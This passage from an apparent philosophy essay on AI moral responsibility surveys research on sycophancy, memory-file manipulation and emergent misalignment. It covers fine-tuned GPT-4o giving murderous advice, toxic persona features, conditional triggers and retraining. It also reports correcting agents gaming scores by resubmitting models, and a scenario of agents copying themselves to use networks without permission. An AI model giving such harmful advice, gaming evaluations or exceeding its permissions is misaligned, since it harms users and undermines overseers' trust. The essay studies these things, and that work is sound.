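Fischer and Ravizza also require receptivity to moral reasons, and the facts can't settle who is right in a moral disagreement. A model's moral judgement may also shift for reasons unrelated to an argument, perhaps because it is answering a second time. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) controls for this. Models rate a dilemma on a seven-point scale. Some then get only a reminder of their earlier rating, while others also get a short argument for a particular point on the scale. Any difference between the two groups must come from the argument. Models later get a counter-argument against the new position, which helps to show whether they agree with whatever they read last.

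Material that makes no argument can also affect models' moral judgements. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that adding negative but morally irrelevant material made models choose less moral actions and disapprove more of other people's behaviour. This effect alone doesn't set models apart, because psychologists have found similar effects in people. But in their written reasoning, the models treated some moral decisions as questions about what someone was *likely* to do, which is a sensible way to predict behaviour but not to decide what is right. The study suggests placing moral responsibility on designers, developers and users instead of the models.

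In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), every model eventually conceded, or at least suspended judgement on, claims that it had firmly rejected at the start, sometimes as "absolutely incorrect". Newer models argued back skilfully and resisted social pressure better, and gave way only when challenged on the grounds of their certainty or on how they were arguing. Their resistance to social pressure is progress, since a model that yields only to arguments is closer to being responsive than one that yields to displeasure. But some of the arguments must have been bad, because the models had been right to reject the claims at the start, if their own evidence was any good.

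Changing what a model says may also leave its behavior unchanged. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) tried to change an agent's opinion, then examined how it did web research. On most measures, agents that had accepted the new opinion behaved much like those that had not. This would be a failure of reactivity only if the opinion gave the agent a reason to do its research differently; otherwise, the agent was right to carry on as before.

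### How long a correction lasts

An objection changes only the context, so its effect normally ends with the conversation unless the software saves a note of it or the developer uses it in training. A saved note can also spread the correction. If Al convinces his agent that the shop is shut on Sundays, and the software adds that note to the context of every other instance that serves him, one complaint can correct them all, whereas complaining to Randy would not correct his colleagues.

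But a model that can't tell good corrections from bad ones will save both to its memory file. Llama-3.1-8B, which gave up about 70 per cent of its right answers under pressure, would fill its file with its critics' mistakes, which would otherwise have disappeared at the end of the session. A short note also tends to keep the conclusion and drop the argument, so a later instance can't judge whether the objection was sound.

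Nikeghbal and colleagues found that models were easier to mislead when they believed they had written the argument. An agent's memory file consists largely of text that the agent takes to be its own, so anyone who could edit the file might mislead the agent more easily that way than by talking to it. This remains a guess, because the experiments didn't use working memory files, but it is a good reason for the software to record who raised each objection and what evidence they gave. The agent's written statement of its confidence before the criticism would also be worth keeping.

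### Tracking reasons and acting for them

If a future model changed its answer after every good objection and after no bad ones, a sceptic could still say that it acted merely in accordance with reasons, not for them. Kant's shopkeeper acts this way when he charges everyone a fair price because cheating would be bad for business, rather than because honesty requires it. The sceptics in *Asymmetric Communication* say much the same of present AI systems.

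Under Fischer and Ravizza's definition, a mechanism is reactive only if, in some possible situation, the agent has a reason to do otherwise and does otherwise *for that reason*. An experiment can show that a model's answer depends on the reason it was given, but that dependence doesn't establish that the model answered for that reason. The direction a sunflower faces also depends on the light, but we don't think the light gives it a reason to turn.

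Functionalists can reply that a sunflower responds to one thing in one way. A model that could tell good objections from bad ones on any subject, ignore irrelevant changes and apply what it had learned to new cases would be doing most of what people mean by acting for a reason. This is a good defence of a model that can do all that, but a weaker one of the models in these experiments, which gave way to coin-toss advice and changed their moral judgements because of irrelevant material.

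Others think that something social is missing. *Asymmetric Communication* draws on an account of meaning as a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which players keep track of one another's commitments. When Randy says he will buy the bourbon, Al may hold him to it, and Randy may hold Al to paying for it. On this account, an agent that gives good answers is a player only if the others can also hold it to its past moves, which is difficult when those moves are lost at the end of each session.

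### Fleig-Goldstein on commitment

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, also thinks responsibility requires commitments, but unlike Keshet he thinks language models already have some. Someone with a normative commitment to honesty may lie now and then, but he accepts criticism for it and is prepared to do better, whereas someone who merely tends to behave honestly may not. Fleig-Goldstein doubts that anyone will be able to identify a model's commitments from its internal states in the foreseeable future, so he looks for a behavioural sign.

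The sign he looks for is how an agent copes when its limits change. He defines a limit, or "constraint", as any fact about the agent that impedes its performance, such as a small memory or a misleading sentence in its context. An agent performs optimally relative to its constraints if no other strategy available to an agent with those constraints would serve the goal better. It has a "meta-reflective capacity" toward the goal if it continues to perform optimally after someone changes the constraints. Suppose a chess program has a good rule for choosing moves when it can look five moves ahead. If it becomes able to look fifty moves ahead but keeps the old rule when a better one is available, it lacks this capacity.

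Fleig-Goldstein claims that this capacity is both necessary and sufficient for a commitment. The limits of this capacity also determine how strong the commitment is. One vegan eats meat when he is very hungry and nothing else is available, while another would starve on a desert island rather than eat it. The second vegan's commitment is stronger, because anything that would defeat it would also defeat the first's, but not vice versa. If one vegan gives in only to hunger and another only to social awkwardness, neither counts as more committed.

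The theory can also distinguish weakness from a principle with exceptions. Two people would eat meat on the island, but only one thinks it is wrong. Extra willpower might stop him, but it would make no difference to the other, whose rule always allowed eating meat to survive.

Fleig-Goldstein sets aside changes to the weights and mostly considers how a deployed model responds to prompts. He compares this to testing an adult by changing his circumstances instead of his upbringing. GPT-3 would answer that 3 + 3 is 6, then apologise and agree when told that it was 7. GPT-4 kept to 6, which he takes as a sign of a real, though limited, commitment to truth. His example of failure is a model that draws an elephant when asked for a room without one. When the user complains, it apologises and draws another. Repeating the mistake after correction reveals a severe limit, though a single mistake would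 count for little.

Whether an agent is to blame depends on the constraint behind its failure. A driver who misses a speed sign because another car is overtaking him dangerously has an excuse. One who misses it because he is upset about work deserves a ticket but can be forgiven. One who is repeatedly drunk should lose his licence, because he has shown he isn't competent to drive. Fleig-Goldstein thinks these categories depend mainly on how far the agent could improve, and that people will have to work out new categories for AI systems, whose faults are often unlike human ones. For now, he thinks, systems that cannot correct themselves depend on human monitoring, and nobody can hold them accountable.

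The theory is useful because it identifies what to test, and it rightly gives more weight to how an agent handles correction than to a single error. But the arithmetic example tests only whether a model keeps a correct answer under pressure. Ma and colleagues trained models to keep their answers under pressure, and some became worse at accepting evidence. Such a model might stick to 6 as firmly as GPT-4 did, but only because it resists correction. To show a commitment to truth, a model must also give up a wrong answer when someone shows it why the answer is wrong. Fleig-Goldstein can accept this requirement, since it follows from his demand that the agent improve when it can.

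His claim that the capacity is sufficient is harder to defend. He says that observing the capacity proves that a limited commitment is present, but this follows only if the theory is true. He also accepts that a toaster that went looking for bread would be committed to making toast, and that a stream flowing around a rock might have a very weak commitment to reaching the bottom of the hill. He can say that these commitments are far too weak for responsibility, but a critic will answer that a stream has no commitment at all, and that making it more intelligent wouldn't obviously give it one.

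Fleig-Goldstein holds that an agent that persistently fails to adjust lacks the capacity to, and so is incompetent and not blameworthy. Society may still lock it up, but only to keep others safe. Applied to people, this view has the odd consequence that nobody is both competent and beyond reform. It would excuse JoJo, the dictator's son, because no criticism could change him, though many people would think his indifference makes him worse.

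### The objection from imitation

A model might pass even a stricter version of this test by imitating people who reason well, because its training text contains many arguments in which someone concedes a good point or rejects a bad one. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, discuss what Haas and colleagues call the "facsimile problem", the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training. They distinguish moral competence, the capacity to weigh moral considerations and reach suitable judgements, from moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility. Good answers are some evidence of competence, though they may not show the understanding in a model that they would in a person. They are even weaker evidence of agency.

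Researchers can make some progress on the first part of the problem by inventing dilemmas unlike anything in the training text, or by changing details that shouldn't matter. A model that relies on familiar patterns should do worse on these tests. The moral distractors are a test of this kind, and the models did do worse. But passing such tests wouldn't show that a model was answerable for its conclusions.

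*Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, a short forum post, explains why people find this possibility so strange. Until recently, everything that could give reasons for its actions could also be held responsible for them. People therefore tested for responsibility by asking for reasons, and had no occasion to ask whether something could give reasons without being responsible. Language models give reasons very well, so that test can no longer settle whether something is responsible. Someone replying to the post thinks models obviously aren't, because a model can't make amends or bear a penalty, its testimony isn't reliable, and it has no continuing existence as a single thing.

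Some of these complaints are easier to deal with than others. A memory file gives an agent a past to answer for, even if other people can edit it. Unreliability in testimony is a matter of degree, and witnesses in court are often unreliable too. Whether an agent can make amends or be penalized depends partly on what property and powers people choose to give it. Experiments on how a model changes its answers can't address the complaint that it feels nothing when it admits a mistake. But when Al asks Randy why there is no bourbon, he wants first of all a truthful reason, so someone who makes that complaint has to explain why answerability requires feeling.

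## A model made harmful by fine-tuning and then corrected

A developer who wants a correction to outlast the conversation can change the model's weights. Since early 2025, researchers have made well-behaved models malicious with a little training, then made them behave well again with a little more. Some philosophers think blame is fundamentally a way of improving people. If they are right, a model that improves this readily seems like a good candidate for blame.

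### How training changes a model

Suppose a developer wants agents like Al's to admit their mistakes. She adds a message to the training data that begins "Your order went wrong because I picked the wrong bottle." The software gives the model the text as far as "because" and checks how probable the model made the next word. The measure of error, called the loss, is

L = −ln P(w)

where P(w) is the probability the model gave to the word that actually follows. When Al's agent wrote to him, the honest word "I" had a score of 2 and the dishonest "the" a score of 1, which gave "I" a probability of 0.73. The loss is therefore 0.31. It would be zero if the model had been certain of "I".

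The software then works out how the loss would respond to a tiny increase in each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂(weight)

The learning rate, η, is a small number the developer chooses. If the two scores were weights, the slope would be −0.27 for "I" and 0.27 for "the". With η set to 1, one step would change the scores to 2.27 and 0.73 and raise the probability of the honest word to 0.82. In a real model, the scores depend on billions of weights, and the same weights produce everything else the model writes. Training on one sentence can therefore change the model's answers to questions unrelated to bourbon.

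In reinforcement learning, the software compares the grader's scores for several answers, because there is no correct message to copy. It then adjusts the model in the same kind of small step, making answers that scored above the average more likely and the others less likely.

Developers call such a number a reward, and a low one serves as a punishment. A model tends to repeat an answer that gets a high number, much as a pigeon pecks a key more if pecking it brings grain. But the pigeon is hungry and wants the grain, whereas the number normally never enters the model's context, and the model need not expect, notice or mind it. The comparison fails for the message about the bottle, because the model did nothing that anyone could reward. Somebody else wrote the sentence, and the software made the model more likely to produce it. Nobody can rule out that training feels like something to a model,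 but the procedure doesn't rely on that.

### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The user had not asked for the flaw, and the assistant gave no warning of it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code about 80 per cent of the time, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026) quotes the model's advice to a woman who was fed up with her husband that "having him killed could be a fresh start".

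Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. "Misalignment" means conduct at odds with what a model's developers intend, and it was emergent because nothing in the training data mentioned husbands or murder. *Nature* published the work in January 2026. The newer GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers about 50 per cent of the time, according to Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*. Models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

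The researchers also trained models on two control sets, and neither made the models harmful. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security.

The secure set shows that training on thousands of coding exercises does no damage by itself. The educational set also did no harm, even though its answers were identical to the harmful ones, so the bad code alone can't have been the cause. The two sets differed in what the code implied about whoever supplied it. A programmer who gives flawed code to a teacher on request is being helpful, while one who slips it to a beginner is malicious. Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational data did no harm because the assistant's answers made sense without any bad intentions. On this reading, the model trained on the harmful set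 learned to be the sort of character who would slip bad code to a beginner. The victim in Strawson's example makes much the same distinction when he resents the man who trod on his hand only if the man meant to do it.

An innocent explanation in the training data greatly reduces the damage but doesn't always prevent it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested GPT-4.1 after training on the educational set. When they wrapped the standard questions in a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1 per cent of the answers were harmful. The rate stayed near zero for models trained on secure code, and GPT-4o showed almost none of the effect.

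The basic finding has held up with other data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on bad advice about medicine, finance and sport gave misaligned answers 27 to 35 per cent of the time when asked about other subjects.

### The toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the new character inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features, each with its own direction. People can often tell what a feature represents from the text that activates it most. The researchers compared GPT-4o before and after it had learned to give bad advice, and picked out the 1,000 of 2.1 million features that had become most active. They then added each feature's direction to the model's activations to see its effect.

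The feature with the most control over misalignment responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o made the model give harmful answers, and subtracting it from the harmful models made such answers much rarer. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed only the feature. Several of the next strongest features concerned sarcasm.

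In the earlier experiments, another language model had written the bad answers under instructions to be bad, and training on thousands of them might have subtly passed on its malice. Wang and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a number for each answer. When they rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, it too became broadly misaligned, and in its written reasoning it sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona. Most of the malice must therefore have been available in the model already.

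Their explanation, which fits the persona selection model, is that a model learns some nasty characters from text. Fine-tuning on bad code makes a nasty character more active, because this makes bad code more probable and so lowers the loss. The character's other habits then become more probable too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this by identifying the persona in the model before any harmful fine-tuning, so the persona can't merely be a description of the damage.

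Researchers have proposed rival explanations for the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes it to erosion of the model's safety training. Erosion can't fully explain it, because Wang and colleagues got about as much misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep its characters apart. To test this, it proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving how the model answers questionnaires in different roles. If the assistant still became harmful, such a collapse would not be necessary for the effect. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that harmful training strengthens features for manipulation, sarcasm and roleplay and weakens those for refusal, empathy and the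 assistant's identity. But most of the features that changed greatly had no obvious connection with good or bad conduct, and Nature Asia (2026) reports that the spread from one task to another remains unexplained.

If the persona explanation is right, the insecure code and the advice about the husband came from one source that affects behavior in very different situations. That is roughly what people mean by a character, and it makes the harmful answers easier to attribute to the model than Rathbun's single attack was. But the character isn't steady, since four out of five of GPT-4o's answers were still harmless.

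### Undoing the damage

Wang and colleagues next tried to correct the GPT-4o model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They trained it on secure code, and after 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. (The paper gives the total as 120 examples, but 35 steps of four make 140.) Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced misaligned answers to 0.5 per cent. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a similar result for three open models. Most kinds of benign training reduced their misalignment to a low level, whether or not the benign data resembled the harmful data.

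On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misconduct had not returned to their original level after 180 steps of retraining. The model retrained on health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated task mainly suppresses the spread of the harm, while training on the original task reverses more of what the model learned. They also warn that other forms of misalignment may be much harder to remove.

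Anthropic's persona vectors offer a way to correct a model without retraining it. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a researcher need only describe a trait in ordinary words. Software then finds the trait's direction, the persona vector v, by the same kind of subtraction of averages that gave the Assistant axis. An operator can then adjust the activations h as the model runs:

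h ← h + αv

A negative α suppresses the trait. Developers can also use the vector to monitor a model, since activations that move along it are a sign that the trait is emerging. But steering doesn't change the weights, so the trait may return as soon as the operator stops.

### Whether the correction lasts

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained the open model Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. About 40 safe examples corrected the model, and it stayed well behaved when the researchers tried to corrupt it a second time. This looked like moral progress, but once they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the corrected model could become harmful again. They tested only one model, but other researchers could easily overlook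 a similar difference in length, which makes small counts like 120 examples harder to interpret.

A corrected model can also pass the usual tests and still give harmful answers to other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. It passed the standard questions. When they told it to write its answers as Python strings, which resembles the original coding tasks, the rate of harmful answers was about ten times higher, but still only 0.41 per cent, so the retraining had largely worked. Mixing ordinary conversation into the insecure code worked much less well. When one part in ten was ordinary conversation, GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time on the standard questions and 25 per cent of the time when the instructions resembled a coding task.

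AI agents can now do some of this corrective work themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set teams of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information, in small open models. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip. The researchers measured success by the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

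(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

For example, a model that is honest in 60 per cent of test cases before training and 90 per cent afterwards has gained 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, closing 75 per cent of the gap. The best methods closed from 26 per cent of the gap for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). They also beat the untrained models on tests the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using about 2,400 examples. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72 per cent for the released version.

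Those correcting the model also needed some supervision, because they cheated in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts. They mostly did so by resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of the reported methods came from cheating.

These are impressive results for faults that researchers already know how to measure. But Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and developers often train models further for unrelated reasons. Sycophancy was the hardest of the ten faults to correct, which fits the earlier finding that training a model to resist pressure can also make it ignore evidence.

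### Blame as correction

Schlick held that people are responsible when punishment or reward would work on them, and J. J. C. Smart later took a similar view. In 1961, Smart gave the example of a boy who hasn't done his homework. If the boy is too stupid to do it, threatening him is pointless. If he is lazy, a threat may get him to work, so it makes sense to hold him responsible, even if his genes and upbringing made him lazy.

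The model that wrote insecure code seems closer to Smart's lazy boy, since its conduct improved after about 120 examples. But the boy does his homework because he expects to be punished otherwise, and the model had no such expectation. If Smart's view counts any treatment that improves conduct as holding something responsible, then a mechanic who adjusts a car's brakes is holding the car responsible. If it counts only treatments that give someone a motive, retraining isn't blame. Fine-tuning also made the model harmful in the first place, and being easy to corrupt doesn't make an agent morally responsible.

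The model passes Schlick's test only on a loose reading, because Schlick was concerned with motives. If a company's model gives murderous advice because an employee trained it on insecure code, the threat of a fine would make the employee check her data next time, but it wouldn't change the model's weights. On a stricter reading of Schlick's theory, the employee is therefore to blame, and retraining the model is a repair.

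Later versions of the theory require more than good behaviour. R. Jay Wallace and others objected that Schlick and Smart reduced blame to rewards and punishments. Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer reply that blame works by making people more sensitive to moral reasons. McGeer regards this sensitivity as a social skill that people develop and maintain through feedback from one another. On this view, when Al is cross with Randy, he is helping Randy see that other people's requests matter.

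Secure code contains no moral reasons, so it would be surprising if a model learned any from 120 examples of it. The examples may have restored a character that already responded to such reasons to some extent, but Dubiński and colleagues give reason to doubt even that. They trained GPT-4.1 on facts from Hitler's life, without naming him, together with an instruction meant to explain away the odd answers: "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested in the training answer format without this instruction, the models almost never claimed to be Hitler. With it, they nearly always did. They also did so fairly often when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A model that responded to this second instruction as a reason would not have claimed to be Hitler, so these models seem to have reacted to the similar wording.

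Training that explained why some conduct is wrong, as Anthropic tries to do with Claude's constitution, might do better. If it made a model recognise a wider range of moral reasons in new situations, Vargas and McGeer would have some basis for saying that it had cultivated moral agency. It would still lack the exchange McGeer describes, in which Randy can answer Al back and Al may discover that he never asked for bourbon. Training has no such check, since an example changes the model's weights whether or not it is fair.

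Even a successful correction would not show that the model was responsible for what it did before. Parents correct toddlers without anyone holding them responsible, and people blame the dead even though it's too late to correct them. Vargas can explain why people blame the dead, because he justifies the practice of blame as a whole by its effects and doesn't require every instance to do some good. But on the same view, improving when corrected, as toddlers do, isn't enough to make something part of the practice.

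### What responsibility is good for

In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) asks what would be lost if AI systems could never be responsible. She reduces the purposes that philosophers have found for blame and praise to two main ones: encouraging responsible behaviour, which prevents harm, and getting people to meet the duties that wrongdoing creates, such as apologising and repairing the harm. She argues that blame is not especially good at either. A driver may keep to the speed limit to avoid a fine without caring about pedestrians, and a prisoner with no money can't compensate anyone.

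Her best example, from the philosopher Bruce Waller, is Toyota. In its early years, the company fired assembly workers who made mistakes, so workers hid them, and cars left the line with several faults. Quality improved enormously after Toyota stopped blaming individuals, thanked workers who reported problems and looked for causes in the whole process.

Gogoshin concludes that people can pursue both purposes without holding AI systems responsible. Unlike humans, she says, AI systems "can be readily reformed", though they can't correct themselves. She would focus on controlling them beforehand. Everyone with a legitimate stake in a system would agree to its use after learning what it does and how often it fails.

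The experiments support Gogoshin's claim about reform, at least for known faults and in the short term. Her claim about self-correction needs some adjustment now that AI agents design corrections for other models, but the corrected models still didn't notice their own faults or decide to fix them. The lesson from Toyota applies mainly to people. No-blame reporting works because a worker on the line knows he fitted a part badly and can say so. The equivalent in an AI company is an engineer who finds bad data in the training set and will be slower to report it if she expects to lose her job. This doesn't excuse someone who released a model knowing it was dangerous, and Gogoshin is less convincing if she means that nobody should blame him either.

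### Education, punishment and surgery

Moral education requires the pupil to take part. A child who is taught not to lie can ask about surprise parties, and her questions help her understand the rule. A model that learns from other people's text contributes nothing like this. It contributes more in reinforcement learning, because the software can strengthen only what the model itself produces. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that this matters. When they rewarded bad answers, models without safety training became much more misaligned than models with it, but when the models learned from ready-made bad answers, safety training made little difference. A model's existing tendencies can therefore affect what training does to it, though this doesn't mean that the model agrees to change.

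An offender doesn't have to agree to a punishment, but he has to know what it is for. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) made three sizes of GPT-4.1 harmful by fine-tuning them on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then retrained them on correct material. At each stage, they asked the models how harmful they were. The models rated themselves as much more harmful after the first fine-tuning than before it, and the ratings fell again after retraining. So the models had some knowledge of their condition at the time. But the retraining didn't include any information about what they had done before, and a developer who wanted a retrained model to know would have to put the old transcripts in its context.

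The self-ratings also improved more than the conduct did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of the trivia models fell from 0.71 to 0.43, based on the worst of ten answers to each question, while their stated preference for harmful options fell from 0.92 to 0.09. The full-sized model's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18, but the two smaller models improved mostly in how they described themselves. People hope that a reformed offender will remember the crime clearly and feel no urge to repeat it, but some retrained models keep a trace of the harmful tendency and have no memory of the fault.

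Brain surgery is the closest comparison to retraining, because it can change conduct without giving the patient any reasons. In 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a man whose paedophilic behaviour stopped when surgeons removed a brain tumour, and returned when the tumour grew back. But the man knew his own history before and after the operation, so he could be ashamed of what he had done and try to make up for it. He also went to hospital himself. A retrained model plays no such part in its own correction.

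The persona explanation suggests another difference between correcting a model and educating a person. Education can make a cruel person kinder. If harmful training works by strengthening a malicious character that was already in the model, benign training probably weakens that character's influence without improving the character. The model goes back to playing a different character, and Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that the right cue can sometimes bring the malicious one back.

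It is also hard to say whether the corrected model is the one that did wrong. Similarity can't settle the question, because the harmful weights are nearly the same as both the corrected weights and the original ones, and nobody would blame the original GPT-4o for the advice about the husband. Descent might settle it, since the corrected weights came from the harmful ones and the original weights did not. Yet a developer can keep all three sets of weights, so the harmful model could be answering customers at the same time as the corrected and original ones. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, the original weights never changed. The training altered only a small add-on, and removing it would have restored the original model.

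Most companies with a harmful model would probably restore the earlier one. If correction matters only for its effect on future conduct, they lose nothing, provided the earlier model behaves as well as a retrained one. But neither model can own up to the harm, because the earlier one didn't do it and the later one has no record of what it did. If the woman had taken the advice about her husband, the duty to explain and make amends would fall to the people who trained and released the model.

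## A proposal to make AI agents pay for their own harms

When an AI agent does damage, the people who ought to make amends may be abroad, bankrupt, dead or impossible to trace. Even a careful owner can't watch everything an agent does. Sparrow briefly imagined docking a guilty machine's wages, if it earned any. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose giving AI agents property that, like wages, a court could take away. They want the threat of losing it to make agents behave better, and don't claim that agents deserve to suffer.

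### Which AI did it

Their opening story is set in 2030. A homeowner lets an agent running on Claude speed up his internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a GPT model, and sends out some small, cheap Qwen models to look around. The homeowner's Alexa and a network-mapping service are also involved. Three months later, two FBI agents tell him that his home has been using other people's networks without permission, including a defence contractor's. The Qwen models no longer exist. The other systems report that they followed their instructions, and nobody recognises the Claude agent that approved one of the changes.

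A court could treat all the Claude copies as one agent, because they started out identical, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory. It could also count the whole group as one, if the models were working toward the same goal. The answer may change over time as an agent gets new weights, instructions and memories. Rathbun, for example, kept its name while its operator switched models. Behaviour isn't a reliable guide either, since two copies can act alike while pursuing different goals. If 700 of 1,200 agents running on the same model joined an attack, someone assigning blame could count one wrongdoer, 700 or 1,200.

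Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identification to mean connecting an agent's action to a human who may be liable for it. "Thick" identification means sorting the AIs themselves into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that a court can penalize the right one.

They explain the need for thick identification with a story about identical twins. Whenever Anna or Betty does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins are partners, and both are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to everything while Betty keeps doing wrong. To deter the twins, a court must punish Betty alone if she cares only about herself, and both of them if they are partners. A court in Brazil faced such a problem and ordered both identical twins to pay child support for the same child, because a DNA test couldn't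 show which was the father and neither would admit it.

Copies of a model may be partners or strangers, and nobody can tell by looking at them.

### How an A-corp would work

The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, it would have legal personality, so it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. AIs would run it, and its human owners would have to disclose their ownership.

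The owner would give a secret digital key to an AI manager, and the law would treat anything done with that key as the A-corp's own act. The manager could issue more limited permissions to other AIs. In the internet story, one copy might be allowed to inspect the network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A shop or bank would check each permission against a public register, so it wouldn't need to know whether today's agent was the same one it dealt with yesterday.

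An ordinary company can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside his job, but an A-corp could not, because the law would recognise no separate agent to blame. Its owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. But a court could make them pay from their other assets if they had given the A-corp too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it to hide a fraud. They would also remain liable for any wrong they ordered.

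Arbel and colleagues expect the incentives created by an A-corp's property to bring together AIs that share a goal, so they don't try to identify those AIs themselves. An AI needs computing power to run at all, and money for most other things, so a manager has good reason to look after the A-corp's assets. Suppose the manager's task is to book a flight to Istanbul, and another copy of the same model has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. The manager might let the other copy compare taxi fares, but it would be foolish to give it control of the account. Managers who trust AIs with conflicting goals will lose money, and their A-corps will fail. The A-corps that survive should be those whose most powerful AIs share a goal.

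The proposal is an ingenious way around the puzzles about identity. An A-corp could outlast every model that ran it, so it would have some of the permanence that Hume thought blame requires. But only its account and legal record would last, and Hume was looking for lasting motives. Competition may well make A-corps coherent, but it weeds out the ones that lose money, which are not always the ones that do harm. Only penalties would make A-corps obey the law, since one that cheated its customers and rarely got caught would thrive, and all its AIs might agree on the plan.

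Arbel and colleagues recognise that voluntary adoption wouldn't be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check its credentials, and people who buy illegal goods would rather not check. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AIs to use A-corps for any significant dealings with the public, and require businesses to verify that they do. This is a smaller legal step than it sounds, since Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that govern themselves partly through software.

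### A fine without fear

Suppose an A-corp sells Al a bottle of bourbon that doesn't exist. He sues, and a court takes the damages from the A-corp's account. The A-corp now has less to spend on stock and computing power, so its manager is less able to pursue its goals. A competent manager would have foreseen this and dealt honestly with Al. It would also have monitored the AIs below it, since their frauds would cost the A-corp just as much.

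The obvious objection is that this treats software as a person. Fines and prison deter people because people have desires and fears, and an AI agent may have neither. Arbel and colleagues reply that they use words like "want" only to describe behaviour. A penalty needs a target that acts toward goals and changes course when one course becomes less favourable, whether or not it feels fear or pain. They point out that *E. coli* swim toward nutrients and away from toxins, and that dodder, a parasitic vine, grows toward tomato plants in preference to wheat. AI agents already adjust in a similar way when a tool is missing or a computer is too slow.

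This is a good answer to anyone who thinks deterrence requires suffering, as Sparrow was inclined to. A chess program doesn't have to suffer to abandon a plan that loses its queen. The comparison with bacteria is less convincing, because a bacterium reacts to chemicals that are already around it, whereas an agent has to connect a future fine with what it is about to do. A language model can at least read about a fine, but we would need experiments to find out whether it gives the fine enough weight.

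If the agent does respond to a fine, fining it comes closer to holding it responsible than retraining it does. Like Smart's lazy boy, a manager that deals honestly with Al to avoid a fine has a motive, or at least something that works like one, so it could pass even a strict version of Schlick's test. Wallace's complaint that blame involves more than rewards and punishments would still apply, because the manager need not understand why it is wrong to cheat Al. Arbel and colleagues accept this, and expect A-corps to obey the law generally even if none of the AIs inside cares about it. Such an agent would have good reason to cheat if it thought it could get away with it.

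### When a penalty deters

Losing a good name is also a penalty, and often a quicker one than a lawsuit. Let G be what an agent gains by cheating, p the chance that someone detects it, and V the value of the agent's reputation. Let c be the cost of replacing its identity with another that serves as well. An agent that gets caught can put up with the loss of its reputation or buy its way out of trouble, and it will choose whichever is cheaper. Reputation therefore deters cheating only if

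p × min(V, c) > G

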